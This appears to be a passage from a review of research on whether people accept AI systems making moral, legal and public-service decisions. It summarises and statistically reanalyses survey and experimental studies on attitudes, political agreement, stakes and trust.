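General attitudes may predict acceptance poorly because they are too far removed from the decision. *Humans feel too special for machines to score their morals* (Purcell and Bonnefon, 2023) asked a representative sample of 446 British adults much more specific questions about how acceptable it would be for AI to measure personal traits from people's digital behaviour, and how well it would do so. For moral traits such as loyalty or racism, 40% of answers were on the unacceptable side and 26% on the acceptable side. Measuring mental health was less acceptable (49% and 24%), and measuring other traits, such as extraversion, was slightly more acceptable (35% and 29%).

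Expected accuracy predicted approval well. For individual traits, the two ratings correlated at 0.31 to 0.65, so expected accuracy accounted for about 10% to 42% of the variance in approval. Ajzen's theory implies that such a specific belief should predict approval well. But a habit of giving high or low ratings would also raise these correlations, and people who find the idea repugnant may say that it wouldn't work.

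Purcell and Bonnefon argue that many people expect AI to misjudge them because they think their own morals are unusual. In two studies, with 495 and 496 Americans, participants completed a questionnaire about their moral values and learned which of 16 profiles they had. They then saw an unlabelled bar chart of how common each profile was and guessed which bar was theirs. In the first study, 88% chose a bar lower than their own. In the second, participants could earn a bonus for a correct guess, but they still underestimated how common their profile was.

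Some of this underestimation follows from the design. Someone with the most common profile can only guess correctly or too low, and by definition more people have common profiles than rare ones, so even random guesses would be too low more often than too high. But very few participants thought they had one of the most common profiles, so they probably also overestimated their uniqueness to some extent.

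In the last study, 506 Americans said whether AI would be better at scoring typical or unusual people, and most thought it would do worse with unusual ones. Those who believed this more strongly expected AI to score their own profile less well, but the association was weak. Both answers were on 100-point scales, and each extra point on the first went with a drop of 0.13 points in expected quality. Someone whose belief was one standard deviation (21 points) stronger than average would rate the expected quality only about 2.7 points lower than someone with an average belief.

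No study measured both how unusual people felt and whether they accepted AI scoring, so the claim that feeling special leads to resistance combines results from different samples. It's a plausible explanation of why someone like Petra wants a human to hear her side, since she may think her circumstances are too unusual for software to understand. But the evidence doesn't show how many people reject machine judgement for this reason, or whether they would object less to a human scorer, because Purcell and Bonnefon didn't ask about one.

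### Good answers from a source people wouldn't ask

People can think highly of a machine's moral reasoning and still not want to consult it. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages about why an action was or wasn't wrong. The actions included robbing someone at gunpoint and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. One passage in each pair came from GPT-4, and the other was the best-rated answer from 68 university students. Participants didn't know that a computer had written any of the passages, and only seven guessed it.

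Participants rated GPT-4's answers as more intelligent, rational, fair, trustworthy and virtuous than the students', and agreed with them more. The average agreement score was −2.10 on a scale from −10 (preferring the computer every time) to 10 (preferring the human every time), so the average participant agreed with the computer's answer in about two more pairs than with the student's.

After learning that a chatbot had written half the passages, participants rated how willing they would be to ask AI for moral advice. The average was 2.38 on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely), below the midpoint. They also thought it fairly unlikely that a computer could ever surpass humans in moral intelligence, averaging 2.62 on the same scale.

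These answers are compatible. It is easier to explain why armed robbery is wrong than to advise someone on whether to move a parent into a care home, and an answer can be better than a student's without being good enough to act on. Aharoni and colleagues don't report whether participants who preferred GPT-4's answers were more willing to ask it for advice. The two averages therefore show that a sample can favour the answers and be reluctant to seek them, but not that the same individuals did both. Most participants had little recent experience with chatbots, so willingness may well be higher now.

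The preference for GPT-4 was stronger for moral wrongs, such as robbery, than for breaches of convention, such as the T-shirt. *The Moral Turing Test* (2024) found a similar pattern. Participants preferred human explanations in scenarios with no moral content, but preferred language models' explanations in personal moral scenarios such as the trolley problem, in which a person can sacrifice one life to save several. The models' choices in these scenarios were more utilitarian than people's, which suggests that people don't dislike all consequentialist reasoning from machines. A good argument may make such reasoning more acceptable, and Dietvorst and Bartels's participants had only a description of the method.

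People may also react differently when a hard choice is their own. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech gave participants a real moral decision and the chance to delegate it. Across two experiments with 5,639 participants, people delegated significantly more often when they could delegate to AI than to another person. One possible reason is that delegating to AI lets them shift responsibility without burdening someone else with an unpleasant choice. An attitude score that accurately predicts approval of machine decisions could therefore still fail to predict whom people would delegate to.

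Machines' advice can also influence people who disapprove of machines making moral decisions. In a 2026 dissertation, Wolff found that AI-generated advice affected decisions in nine sacrificial dilemmas about as much as human advice did.

### Does attitude matter less when more is at stake?

A favourable attitude could raise acceptance by the same amount in every kind of moral decision, or it could matter more in some than in others. A simple model separates these possibilities:

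willingness = average + a × attitude + s × stakes + k × attitude × stakes

Here attitude is the number of standard deviations above or below the mean, and stakes is 0 for an everyday dilemma and 1 for a life-or-death one. The effect of attitude is *a* in everyday dilemmas and *a* + *k* in life-or-death ones. If *k* is zero, people who like AI are more willing to let a machine decide in both kinds of dilemma, but everyone's willingness falls by the same amount when lives are at stake.

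The table gives two invented examples on a seven-point scale, with an average of 4.0 in everyday dilemmas, a = 0.4 and s = −1.5. The favourable person's attitude is one standard deviation above the mean, and the unfavourable person's is one below.

| Person | Value of k | Everyday | Life or death | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Unfavourable | 0 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
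| Favourable | −0.2 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Unfavourable | −0.2 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

In both examples, the favourable person is more willing in both kinds of dilemma. Armbruster and Strobel's result for general acceptance of AI therefore shows that attitude shifts the level of willingness, but it doesn't show which value of k is correct.

The familiarity result doesn't establish that stakes change a predictor's effect, because a coefficient can be significant in one kind of dilemma and non-significant in the other without the two differing significantly. Suppose the coefficients were −0.20 and −0.05, each with a standard error of 0.064, which is typical for a sample of 247. Only the first would be significant. If the two estimates were independent, their difference of 0.15 would have a standard error of about 0.09 and would not be significant. The result for people's own moral choices is stronger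 evidence, because two significant coefficients with opposite signs must differ significantly. But a person's moral choice isn't an attitude toward AI, and choosing whether to sacrifice a life is very different from any choice in an everyday dilemma.

People's moral conviction about a decision may matter more than its stakes. In another of their studies, Dietvorst and Bartels asked 405 people whether they would prefer a human or an equally accurate algorithm for each of six decisions, ranging from handing out coupons to choosing whom to rescue from a flood. People preferred a human more strongly when they felt more moral conviction about the decision. How important they considered the decision, including how high its stakes were, did not further predict their preference after the analysis controlled for moral conviction and the type of decision.

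Arlinghaus, Straßmann and Dix found in *Increased morality through social communication or decision situation* that their 317 German participants followed a robot's recommendation more often in non-moral decisions than in moral ones. Giving the robot a friendlier, more personal style of speech didn't make people follow it more.

Decisions with equally high stakes can also produce different reactions. In a study by Laakasuo's team, people were less accepting of ending a patient's life support when an AI made the decision than when a human doctor did, even if the AI was only an adviser (University of Turku, *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less*). There was no such gap when the decision was to keep life support on. A patient's life was at stake in both cases, so the objection seems to depend on what the machine decides to do. Averaging over several life-or-death dilemmas could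 therefore hide large differences between them.

Acceptance depends a good deal on the kind of decision. In Eriksson and colleagues' survey, differences between the 100 items accounted for 36.7% of the variance in individual ratings. Experience with AI accounted for about 5% of the variance in people's adjusted averages. These percentages describe different things, but they suggest that what the machine would decide predicts a person's approval better than how much they have used AI.

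Attitudes toward AI can make little difference to ratings of the least acceptable decisions, because people who like AI reject them almost as firmly as everyone else. Letting AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons, for example, had an average acceptability of 1.31 on the seven-point scale. Even if everyone in the less favourable half of the sample gave the lowest possible answer, the more favourable half could average only 1.62, so the gap between the halves can't exceed 0.62 points. The gap could be several times as large for a use with an average near the middle of the scale.

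## What happens when the verdict clashes with a person's own moral views?

People may accept or reject a machine's verdict because of their own moral views, even when their attitude toward AI would suggest the opposite response. Agreement with the verdict is therefore a competing predictor of acceptance. Liu and Moore measured both agreement and attitude in three preregistered experiments with 804 native English speakers.

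### The loan manager and the judge

The eight scenarios described a reliable AI system that looks for statistical anomalies in an organisation's decisions. Liu and Moore expected the verdicts in four of them to appeal to liberals, including the one against the loan manager who rejected unusually many same-sex couples. They expected the other four to appeal to conservatives, including one against a judge who had ruled against corporations in pollution cases much more often than average. Participants read two scenarios in experiments 1 and 3 and one in experiment 2.

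Participants also completed the GAAIS and rated their politics from 1 (very left-wing) to 7 (very right-wing). The analysis controlled for both GAAIS scores when estimating the effects of politics and the verdict's direction. The questionnaires and scenarios came in random order, so judging a verdict first could have influenced the GAAIS answers of about half the participants.

The table gives the correlation between the positive subscale of the GAAIS and each rating.

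| Rating | Experiment 1 (201 people) | Experiment 2 (301) | Experiment 3 (302) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to act | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Trust | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.41 |
| Fairness | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.28 (using AI), 0.39 (its recommendation) |

In experiment 1, people with favourable attitudes trusted the verdict more and thought it fairer, but they were not credibly more willing to have the manager or judge investigated. A result is credible here if its 95% interval excludes zero. In experiment 2, attitudes did not credibly predict any of the three ratings. In experiment 3, hopes for AI accounted for about 17% of the variance in trust but only about 1% of the variance in willingness to act.

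In experiment 3, the bank or court had already opened an investigation, and participants rated whether it should take the more serious step of suspending the manager or judge until the investigation ended. Average willingness to suspend was 3.15 on a five-point scale, compared with about 3.9 for opening an investigation in the first two experiments.

Attitudes explained 17% of the variance in trust but 1% of the variance in willingness, and random error in the single-item outcomes can't fully explain that gap. Trust and willingness correlated at 0.46 in experiment 3, which would be unlikely if the willingness item were mostly noise. If attitudes affected willingness only through trust, the two would be expected to correlate at about 0.19 (0.41 × 0.46), but the observed correlation was 0.11.

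The 17% figure is also the highest of the three experiments. The trust item was the same in all three, yet its correlation with hopes for AI rose from −0.01 in experiment 2 to 0.41 in experiment 3, a difference of more than five standard errors. Experiment 3 had more men and used slightly different scenarios, but neither change obviously explains so large a difference. Weighted by the number of participants, the average correlation across the three experiments is about 0.20 for trust and 0.09 for willingness to act, or 4% and less than 1% of the variance.

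Even the small correlation with willingness in experiment 3 is uncertain. Its published interval, 0.03 to 0.18, is so narrow that the analysis must have counted each person's two ratings as separate observations. With one observation per person, the interval would run from about 0 to 0.22.

### Did liberals shift more than conservatives?

To test whether people favour verdicts that suit their politics, Liu and Moore used a model of the same form as the earlier one for attitude and stakes, with k now measuring the interaction between politics and the verdict's direction:

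rating = average + p × conservatism + v × direction + k × conservatism × direction + effects of attitudes and age

Direction is 0 for a verdict that suits liberals and 1 for one that suits conservatives. For willingness to act in experiment 1, p was −0.16, v was −0.59 and k was 0.31. One unit of conservatism is about 1.35 points on the seven-point political scale. The table shows the predicted willingness to act of three people with the same attitudes toward AI. Each figure is the difference, in standard deviations, from the middle person's willingness to act on a verdict that suits liberals.

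| Political position | Verdict suits liberals | Verdict suits conservatives | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (left-wing) | 0.16 | −0.74 | −0.90 |
| 3.3 (sample average) | 0 | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| 4.6 (slightly right of centre) | −0.16 | −0.44 | −0.28 |

The left-wing person is the most willing of the three to act on a verdict that suits liberals and the least willing to act on one that suits conservatives. The direction of the verdict also affects this person's willingness the most. Liu and Moore had predicted the opposite because earlier research had found more rigid thinking among conservatives.

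One possible explanation is that the samples leaned left. About 60% of participants in each experiment were left of the political midpoint, and only 14% to 20% were right of it. Experiment 1 had about 41 people on the right, too few to learn much about how committed conservatives respond.

The sample's politics can't fully explain the result, though, because the model predicts that even someone at the political centre would be 0.43 standard deviations less willing to act on a verdict that suits conservatives. The scenarios may have differed in seriousness. Many people who aren't left-wing see an unusually high rate of rejecting same-sex couples as discrimination, whereas a judge who often rules against polluters may have heard strong cases.

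The evidence that liberals shift more is weaker for trust and fairness. In experiment 2, the model's predictions for the two kinds of verdict are equal at a political position of about 4.3 for trust and 4.0 for fairness. Both are close to the midpoint of 4, so people equally far to the left and right would shift by similar amounts. Liberals in the sample shifted more mainly because they were further from the centre.

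The results of experiment 2 also depend partly on what Liu and Moore expected. They used a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with a prior, an expectation set in advance. Their prior for the interaction was 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the combined estimate for willingness to act was 0.19, with a standard deviation of 0.09. Removing the prior gives a rough estimate from the data alone:

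(0.19 / 0.09² − 0.30 / 0.15²) / (1 / 0.09² − 1 / 0.15²) ≈ 0.13

Its standard error would be about 0.11, so experiment 2 would not establish the effect by itself. The same calculation for experiment 1 leaves the estimate at about 0.31.

Experiment 3 measured people's support for LGBTQ+ rights and for environmental protection instead of their general politics. People whose support for LGBTQ+ rights was one standard deviation higher were 0.21 standard deviations more willing to suspend a person when the verdict suited liberals, but about equally willing when it suited conservatives (−0.01). For environmental protection, the differences were 0.15 and −0.14. The analysis used results from experiment 1 as its priors, so these estimates aren't a fully independent replication.

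In experiment 3, agreement with the verdict predicted willingness to act more strongly than trust, while hopes about AI predicted trust more strongly than willingness to act. For willingness to act, the interaction coefficients were −0.22 for LGBTQ+ rights and −0.29 for the environment, and the coefficients for hopes were 0.04 and 0.05. For trust, the interaction coefficients were −0.12 and −0.04, and those for hopes were 0.26 and 0.23. A questionnaire about AI may therefore help predict who will trust a verdict, but a question about the issue is a better guide to who will want someone to act on it.

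Cornil, Claudy and Calderon Urbina (2025) report in *Algorithm Aversion is Motivated* that liberals were more willing to accept AI in policy-making when the existing policy leaned conservative, and conservatives were more willing when it leaned liberal. Each side also thought AI was more impartial in those cases. People seem to welcome AI when it might change a policy they dislike, even before it has recommended anything. In *How do people react to political bias in generative Artificial Intelligence?*, three experiments with 513 people found that those who thought generative AI's content matched their politics accepted it more and relied on it more.

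Favouring a verdict that fits one's own views can be rational. An anomaly in a loan manager's decisions has several possible causes. A participant who believes discrimination is common has a reason to think it the likely cause, while one who believes it is rare may reasonably want more evidence before anyone is investigated. The experiments don't distinguish such reasoning from a wish to see one's own side proved right.

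### Attitudes toward AI can distort the evidence too

A favourable attitude toward AI is a prior belief that can affect how people read evidence. Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, tested this with two German samples of 1,692 and 2,464 people. Participants in the first study saw a small table about applications for parking permits. In one version, clerks had 348 satisfied applicants and 98 dissatisfied ones, while a fully automated AI system had 202 and 41. The AI had a larger share of satisfied applicants, 83% against 78%, but readers had to compare proportions to see this. Other participants saw the figures swapped, or saw them attributed to two unnamed municipalities.

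With the municipalities, GAAIS scores didn't predict who chose the correct answer. With clerks and AI, people whose attitudes strongly favoured the correct answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose it than people who saw the neutral labels, and people whose attitudes strongly opposed it were more than 20 points less likely. The second study found a similar pattern for the safety of self-driving cars. For predictions of reoffending, unwelcome evidence led to more errors, but welcome evidence didn't significantly reduce them.

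Showing sceptics that a machine performs well may not persuade them, because some will misread the figures. Attitudes could also influence trust in a verdict by changing how people interpret the evidence. If two people read that an AI has found an anomaly, the one who expects AI to be right may consider the evidence stronger.

### Vaccinating prisoners before teachers

None of Liu and Moore's scenarios had a human auditor flag the manager or judge, so their participants might have responded the same way to a human's verdict. Lünich and Kieslich (2022), in *Exploring the roles of trust and social group preference on the legitimacy*, varied both the decider and the decision. They surveyed 1,602 German adults in spring 2021, when COVID-19 vaccines were scarce in Germany. Respondents read that either a computer system or the country's standing commission on vaccination had given priority to either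 teachers or prisoners.

Respondents had much preferred early vaccination for teachers, rating it 4.31 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.09 for prisoners. They then rated the legitimacy of the decision they had read about. These ratings were 0.66 points lower when the decision put prisoners first, and which group came first explained about 8% of their variance. Whether the computer or the commission had decided made little difference.

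Lünich and Kieslich expected trust in the decider to soften the reaction to an unpopular decision, but it didn't. Trust in the particular decider was also unrelated overall to how legitimate people rated the decision. This is surprising, because people who tend to choose high ratings would usually do so on both measures, so the result needs replication. General trust in AI systems did predict whether people thought computers were a good way to distribute vaccines (a standardised coefficient of 0.56, or about 31% of the variance), but that outcome is close to approval in principle. Lünich and Kieslich didn't test whether general trust predicted how legitimate people found a particular decision.

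The legitimacy score combines acceptance with approval. Its four items include "I accept the decision" and "I agree with the decision", but a person can accept a decision without agreeing with it, as when a citizen accepts an election result but wishes the other party had won. Respondents made little distinction between the four items, which had an alpha of 0.95, implying an average correlation of about 0.83. Because the score includes agreement, it is bound to fall when people dislike the outcome.

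Even so, the preference for teachers over prisoners was 2.22 points, more than three times the gap in legitimacy. The two scales have different labels, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many people saw some legitimacy in a decision they would not have made.

### Algorithms that favour one group

People can also agree or disagree with the rule a machine follows. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 598 Americans about an algorithm that recommends job applicants for interview and 595 about one that recommends defendants for release on bail. Some read that the algorithm treats similar people equally whatever their demographic group (fair). Others read that it prioritises either groups that have historically faced discrimination (affirmative) or groups that have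 historically been favoured (discriminatory). A control group read nothing about how it treats different groups.

The kind of algorithm accounted for 14% to 24% of the variance in ratings of fairness, trust, objectivity and support. Participants rated the fair algorithm highest. They also rated it fairer than the one in the control condition, so they apparently didn't assume equal treatment. They rated the discriminatory algorithm lowest in hiring, but in bail decisions they rated the affirmative algorithm about as low.

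Politics made no significant difference to opinions of the fair algorithm. But in hiring, liberals rated the affirmative algorithm about as favourably as the fair one, while conservatives rated it about as unfavourably as the discriminatory one. The interaction between politics and the kind of algorithm accounted for only 2% to 3% of the variance, much less than the kind of algorithm did on its own. In bail decisions, the pattern was similar but the interaction was not significant. White participants viewed the affirmative bail algorithm less favourably than others did.

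Lima and colleagues trace these disagreements to different beliefs about who is marginalised. Liberals were more likely to name several groups, including racial minorities, when asked which groups were historically marginalised in their country. The scenarios didn't specify any groups, so participants may have pictured different beneficiaries. Some participants first read two paragraphs explaining that hiring or bail decisions were historically unjust, but this didn't change their opinions of any algorithm.

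These results make it harder to use beliefs about objectivity to predict acceptance, as the ATAS does. In the bail experiment, White participants and other participants read the same description of the affirmative algorithm but disagreed about how objective it was. People may judge a machine more objective because they approve of what it does, in which case their belief in its objectivity is partly a result of acceptance. The problem should be smaller for the ATAS, whose questions are about algorithms in general.

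### Can accepting the decider be separated from approving of its decision?

When software rules in their favour, people may call the ruling fair without having changed their minds about machine judges. Their reaction to losing would reveal more about whether they accept software as the decider. *For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024) compared reactions to winning and losing in experiments on workplace decisions. In the first, 177 students imagined a dispute with another intern, which either a human resources manager or an AI system settled for or against them. They rated the decider's fairness on a seven-point scale.

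Losing lowered the manager's rating by 1.84 points and the AI's by 0.89. The two ratings didn't differ significantly when participants won, but the AI was rated 0.72 points higher when they lost. A second experiment, with 421 Americans and a dispute over a bonus, found the same pattern, with the AI rated 0.53 points higher after a loss. The outcome affected ratings more than the decider did. These experiments didn't measure general attitudes toward AI, so they can't show whether people who like AI accept a loss more readily.

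Liu and Moore's results bear on that question indirectly. They tested whether agreeing with the verdict mattered more or less to people who view AI favourably, but allowing for such a difference didn't consistently improve their predictions. In experiment 3, people who view AI favourably therefore seem to have trusted verdicts more than other people did, by about the same amount whether or not they agreed with them. This suggests that their trust was partly acceptance of the decider. Attitudes hardly predicted willingness to act in either case.

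A better test would first record each person's attitude toward AI and their own view of the right outcome, then show everyone the same decisions, made by either a human or a machine. If the attitude score measures acceptance of machine deciders, it should predict reactions to the machine's decisions better than reactions to the human's, especially among people who disagree with the outcome. If it predicts both equally well, as attitudes toward robots may have done in the robot nurse study, it may reflect a general readiness to accept authority or to give high ratings.

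Studies of verdicts that clash with people's views also depend on people noticing the clash. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), participants discussed unfamiliar political topics or the division of public funds with a language model, without knowing that it might have a liberal or conservative bias. The biased models shifted opinions and spending decisions even among people with opposing politics. Someone who would reject an openly partisan verdict may therefore still be influenced by a model if they don't notice its bias.

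## Do attitudes predict acceptance in courts, hiring and public services?

Someone who accepts a machine's decision because it suits their politics may reject the next one, so asking the same people about many decisions is a better test of their attitudes. It also helps to study settings other than American criminal courts, which have had more than their share of attention. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies of how fair people find algorithmic decisions. Eleven were about criminal justice and seven about work, and 23 took place in the United States.

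### Forty-six disputes in Japan

Fujita and Watamura had each of their Japanese participants rate how much they preferred AI to a human judge in 46 disputes. Among the 1,384 people in the first study, demographics explained 1.2% of the variance in ratings of institutional disputes and 0.7% in ratings of interpersonal ones. Older people were slightly more willing to let AI settle institutional disputes, and people with more education had a slightly stronger preference for a human in interpersonal ones.

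People differed a great deal, but demographics explained little of the difference. The published means and standard deviations imply that differences between people's average ratings account for more than half of the variance in individual ratings, while differences between the 46 disputes account for only about 3%. The type of dispute, which Fujita and Watamura emphasise, had a very consistent but small effect. Most people moved toward a human judge when a dispute was interpersonal, and the average shift was 0.24 points on a four-point scale. A person who wanted a human judge for a stolen patent usually wanted one for a divorce too. Some of this consistency may come from people who gave every dispute the same rating, but there is still plenty of variation between people that attitudes might explain.

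The second study measured attitudes. In December 2024, Fujita and Watamura recruited 1,818 people and kept 596. Participants completed two eight-item scales, one on what they expected from AI and one on the risks they saw in it. They then read that the disputes were either common or rare, and either emotional or calm, and rated the same 46 disputes from 1 (definitely AI) to 5 (definitely a human).

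Expectations of AI were the strongest predictor of these ratings, with an effect size of 0.252, compared with 0.041 for perceived risk. According to *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), other research on how the public evaluates AI has also found that perceived benefits affect acceptance more than perceived risks do.

The figure of 0.252 is a partial eta squared, which compares the variance a predictor explains only with the variance that nothing in the model explains:

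partial η² = variance explained by the predictor / (variance explained by the predictor + unexplained variance)

It can also be calculated from the published test statistic, F = 197.43 with 586 degrees of freedom:

partial η² = 197.43 / (197.43 + 586) ≈ 0.252

The formula leaves out the variance that the other predictors explain, so 0.252 is the share of the remaining variance that expectations explain, not their share of the total. If risk perceptions, gender and the other predictors explained 15% of the total variance, for example, expectations would explain about 21% of it and about 64% would be unexplained.

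Even so, the association is strong, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.50 with the other predictors held constant. One reason is that the scales, as Fujita and Watamura describe them, were about AI in law, so they matched the outcome much more closely than a general questionnaire such as the GAAIS would. A person who expects AI to be a good judge will be more willing to have it judge. Another reason is that the outcome was an average over 46 ratings, which removes most random error.

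Personality had a much weaker influence. Agreeableness, the best personality predictor of expectations, had a partial eta squared of 0.034, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.18.

The 0.252 for expectations is not comparable with the figures for dispute type. The expectations figure concerns differences between people, while the dispute-type figure depends on how consistently each person separates the two types, so a tiny shift can produce a large value if nearly everyone makes it. The second study reports 0.021 for dispute type, which would suggest that the person matters twelve times as much as the case, but the same calculation in the first study gives about 0.41, which would suggest that the case matters more. The split of the variance in individual ratings is a better guide to their relative importance because it puts people and disputes on the same scale.

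#### Which side of the midpoint?

Fujita and Watamura's second study used a scale from 1 to 5, on which higher ratings favoured a human judge and 3 was labelled "neither". The average rating was 3.12 for interpersonal disputes and 2.67 for institutional ones, so the institutional average was on the AI side. Fujita and Watamura conclude that people preferred a human judge to some degree in both, but they compared the averages with 2.5, the midpoint of the four-point scale in their first study.

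Participants favoured AI even more clearly when they rated individual disputes. The average rating was below 3, on the AI side of the scale, for all 46 disputes except divorce, child custody and helping someone to commit suicide. The red-light crash averaged 2.43, so the average participant would side with Jonas, who is happy to let software settle his case, over Petra, who wants a human to hear hers.

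The two published averages also look too high. The mean of all 46 disputes is about 2.60, and if every dispute belongs to one of the two groups, the two groups can't both average more than that. Grouping the disputes as in the second study's factor analysis gives about 2.46 for institutional disputes and 2.91 for interpersonal ones, so both lean toward AI. The total scores also lean toward AI. A person who answered "neither" to everything would score 138, but men averaged 115 and women 124. The group that leaned furthest toward a human judge, women who had read that the disputes were common and emotional, averaged 129.

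In the first study, by contrast, 44 of the 46 averages were on the human side of the midpoint. It had no neutral option, so undecided people may have chosen a human. The instructions and samples also differed, and people may have become more used to AI between the studies. These studies can't separate the explanations.

#### Two thirds excluded

The second study excluded 67% of its recruits. Of the 1,818 people recruited, 1,075 passed the attention checks, but 479 of those then failed to say correctly whether the disputes they had read about were common and whether they were emotional. Those who remained were older on average, and more often women, than those excluded.

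Excluding people who don't read the questions usually strengthens correlations, so the association with expectations might be weaker in the whole population. The comprehension questions also came after people were randomly assigned to different descriptions. After the exclusions, 206 people remained in the group that read about common, emotional disputes, compared with between 124 and 141 in each of the other three. If some descriptions were easier to remember, the remaining groups may differ in more than what they read. The reported interaction between gender and the two descriptions was barely significant (p = 0.044), and it disappeared when the 479 excluded people were included. The finding about expectations is less vulnerable to this problem because it doesn't depend on comparing the groups.

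The study shows that a specific attitude predicts preference well. It did not measure trust in Japanese courts, the personal importance of each dispute or the accuracy of the AI, so it does not show whether the attitude predicts preference better than these variables would.

### Criminal judgment and job interviews in Italy

General trust in automation was a much weaker predictor in *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* (2026), a survey of 610 people by researchers in Milan and Trento. The paper uses "algority" to mean a person's tendency to treat an algorithm as an authority where they might otherwise defer to a human expert. The researchers first recruited computer science students in Milan, then used snowball sampling, in which participants recruit others. More than 60% of the sample was under 26.

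Participants answered five questions about trust in automation and nine about whether automated systems perform perfectly. They also said whether they would prefer a human, AI or a combination to decide a criminal case, conduct a job interview or assess their credit, and whether they would follow a navigation system or a friend who suggested a different route. These answers measure preferences and intentions, so the survey can't show which one participants would follow when driving.

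Trust in automation correlated at 0.18 with preferring AI in criminal judgment, and at 0.16 with both preferring it in credit assessment and following the navigation system. Each correlation corresponds to about 3% of the variance. Belief in perfect performance had similar or weaker correlations. General attitude was the best predictor the survey measured, but it was similarly weak in all three cases.

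The results for jobs were weaker still. People with high and low trust in automation did not differ significantly in how reliable they thought an algorithm's predictions about job-seeking were. They did differ in their preferences about job interviews, but the effect size was only 0.09. However, job matching is described in the paper's abstract as a setting where trust is particularly associated with deference.

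The use of single questions explains part of the gap between these correlations and the 0.50 in Japan. If one question about criminal judgment has a reliability of 0.5, correcting for random error in both measures would raise the correlation from 0.18 to 0.18 / √(0.80 × 0.5), or about 0.28. The rest of the gap may arise because trusting automation in general is less closely related to wanting an AI judge than expecting AI to do well in law is.

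In criminal cases, people who wanted a human and AI to decide together trusted automation more than people who wanted a human to decide alone. The comparisons did not show that people who wanted AI to decide alone trusted automation more than either of the other groups. A favourable attitude may therefore be a weaker predictor of accepting a fully automated court than of accepting an arrangement like the AAA's, in which a human arbitrator reviews the machine's draft.

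### Predicting burglaries and skin cancer

Wenzelburger, König and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms in the public sector. Why context matters*, measured four possible predictors of acceptance in one survey: general attitude, trust in the organisations involved, the personal importance of the problem and the system's performance. They recruited 2,661 people from a German online panel and assigned each to one of two systems. One predicted where burglaries were likely so police could watch those areas more closely, and the other predicted who was at risk of skin cancer so doctors could screen them more often.

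The outcome was approval in principle, measured by four questions on whether participants supported using such systems or would rather leave the decisions to humans. Average support was 0.62 for the policing system and 0.66 for the medical one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers measured technophobia, the general attitude, with ten questions about humans and machines. For personal importance, they asked how much participants valued security or health. They measured trust in parliament, the courts, the police and public administration in the policing version, and in the health ministry, the health system, doctors and hospitals in the medical one. They varied performance experimentally by showing some participants examples of systems that detected 5% to 15% of burglaries or cancers, and others examples of systems that detected 85% to 95%.

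The published coefficients compare the lowest possible score on each scale with the highest. Technophobia lowered support for predictive policing by 0.61, while personal importance raised it by 0.17, institutional trust by 0.11 and high performance by 0.03. Hardly anyone scores at either extreme on technophobia, so the table converts the coefficients into the expected difference in support, in standard deviations, between people one standard deviation apart on a predictor. For performance, it compares the two experimental groups.

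| Predictor | Policing | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Technophobia | −0.38 | −0.26 |
| Personal importance of security or health | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Trust in the institutions | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Wanting more transparency from public institutions | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| High instead of low performance | 0.13 | 0.13 |

General attitude was the best predictor of support in both versions. This may be partly due to similar wording, because the technophobia questions were about humans and machines, and some of the support questions offered human decision-making as the alternative. Someone who dislikes machines taking over from people would answer both sets the same way.

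Personal importance and trust mattered roughly equally, each about a third to a half as much as technophobia. Worry about the problem also mattered. Support for the medical system was 0.09 higher, on the scale from 0 to 1, among people who were very worried about skin cancer than among those who weren't worried at all. Wanting transparency mattered only for policing, perhaps because people see more need to guard against abuse when the state is watching them than when a doctor is.

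Wenzelburger and colleagues conclude that performance matters much less than the social context. However, going from low to high performance changed support about as much as one standard deviation of trust did. This effect is surprisingly modest for such a large improvement in performance. A system that misses nine burglaries out of ten still had average support of 0.60.

The researchers suggest this may be because participants had nothing to compare the figures with, since they didn't know how many burglaries the police could predict without the system. A detection rate also doesn't count false alarms, so a program that flagged every street would detect every burglary and still be useless. Many participants also spent too little time on the introductory text to take it in. The result therefore doesn't show that people are indifferent to whether a system works.

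### Does trust in an organisation extend to its software?

People who trust a public agency may assume that it has chosen good software and will correct any mistakes. Researchers call this trust transfer, and *From institutional trust to AI adoption* applies the idea to digital public services in China. The German survey modestly supports the idea, with coefficients of 0.11 and 0.13 after accounting for technophobia.

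Other evidence suggests that agencies have difficulty creating trust when they introduce a system. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a Belgian experiment in which information about ethical AI had little effect on people's trust or their support for government policy. Their existing trust in government or in AI, and their privacy concerns, were better predictors. Trust in government may also already be low. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports a survey of 1,198 people about tax, welfare and bail decisions, in which average trust in government was 3.01 on a 1-to-7 scale. In the same survey, 49% wanted their government to use less AI and 19% wanted more.

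Trust in an institution does not always increase acceptance. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) asked people whether the benefits of generative AI outweigh its risks in legal advice and mediation, a form of approval in principle. People who believed that AI can make fair recommendations were more favourable, with standardised coefficients of 0.23 for advice and 0.26 for mediation. How fair they thought the existing legal system was, how much they knew about AI and how much they used it made no difference. In the German vaccination study, trust in the decider did not predict how legitimate people found its decision. Kaun and colleagues found that people with more trust in public institutions tended to be less favourable to automated services.

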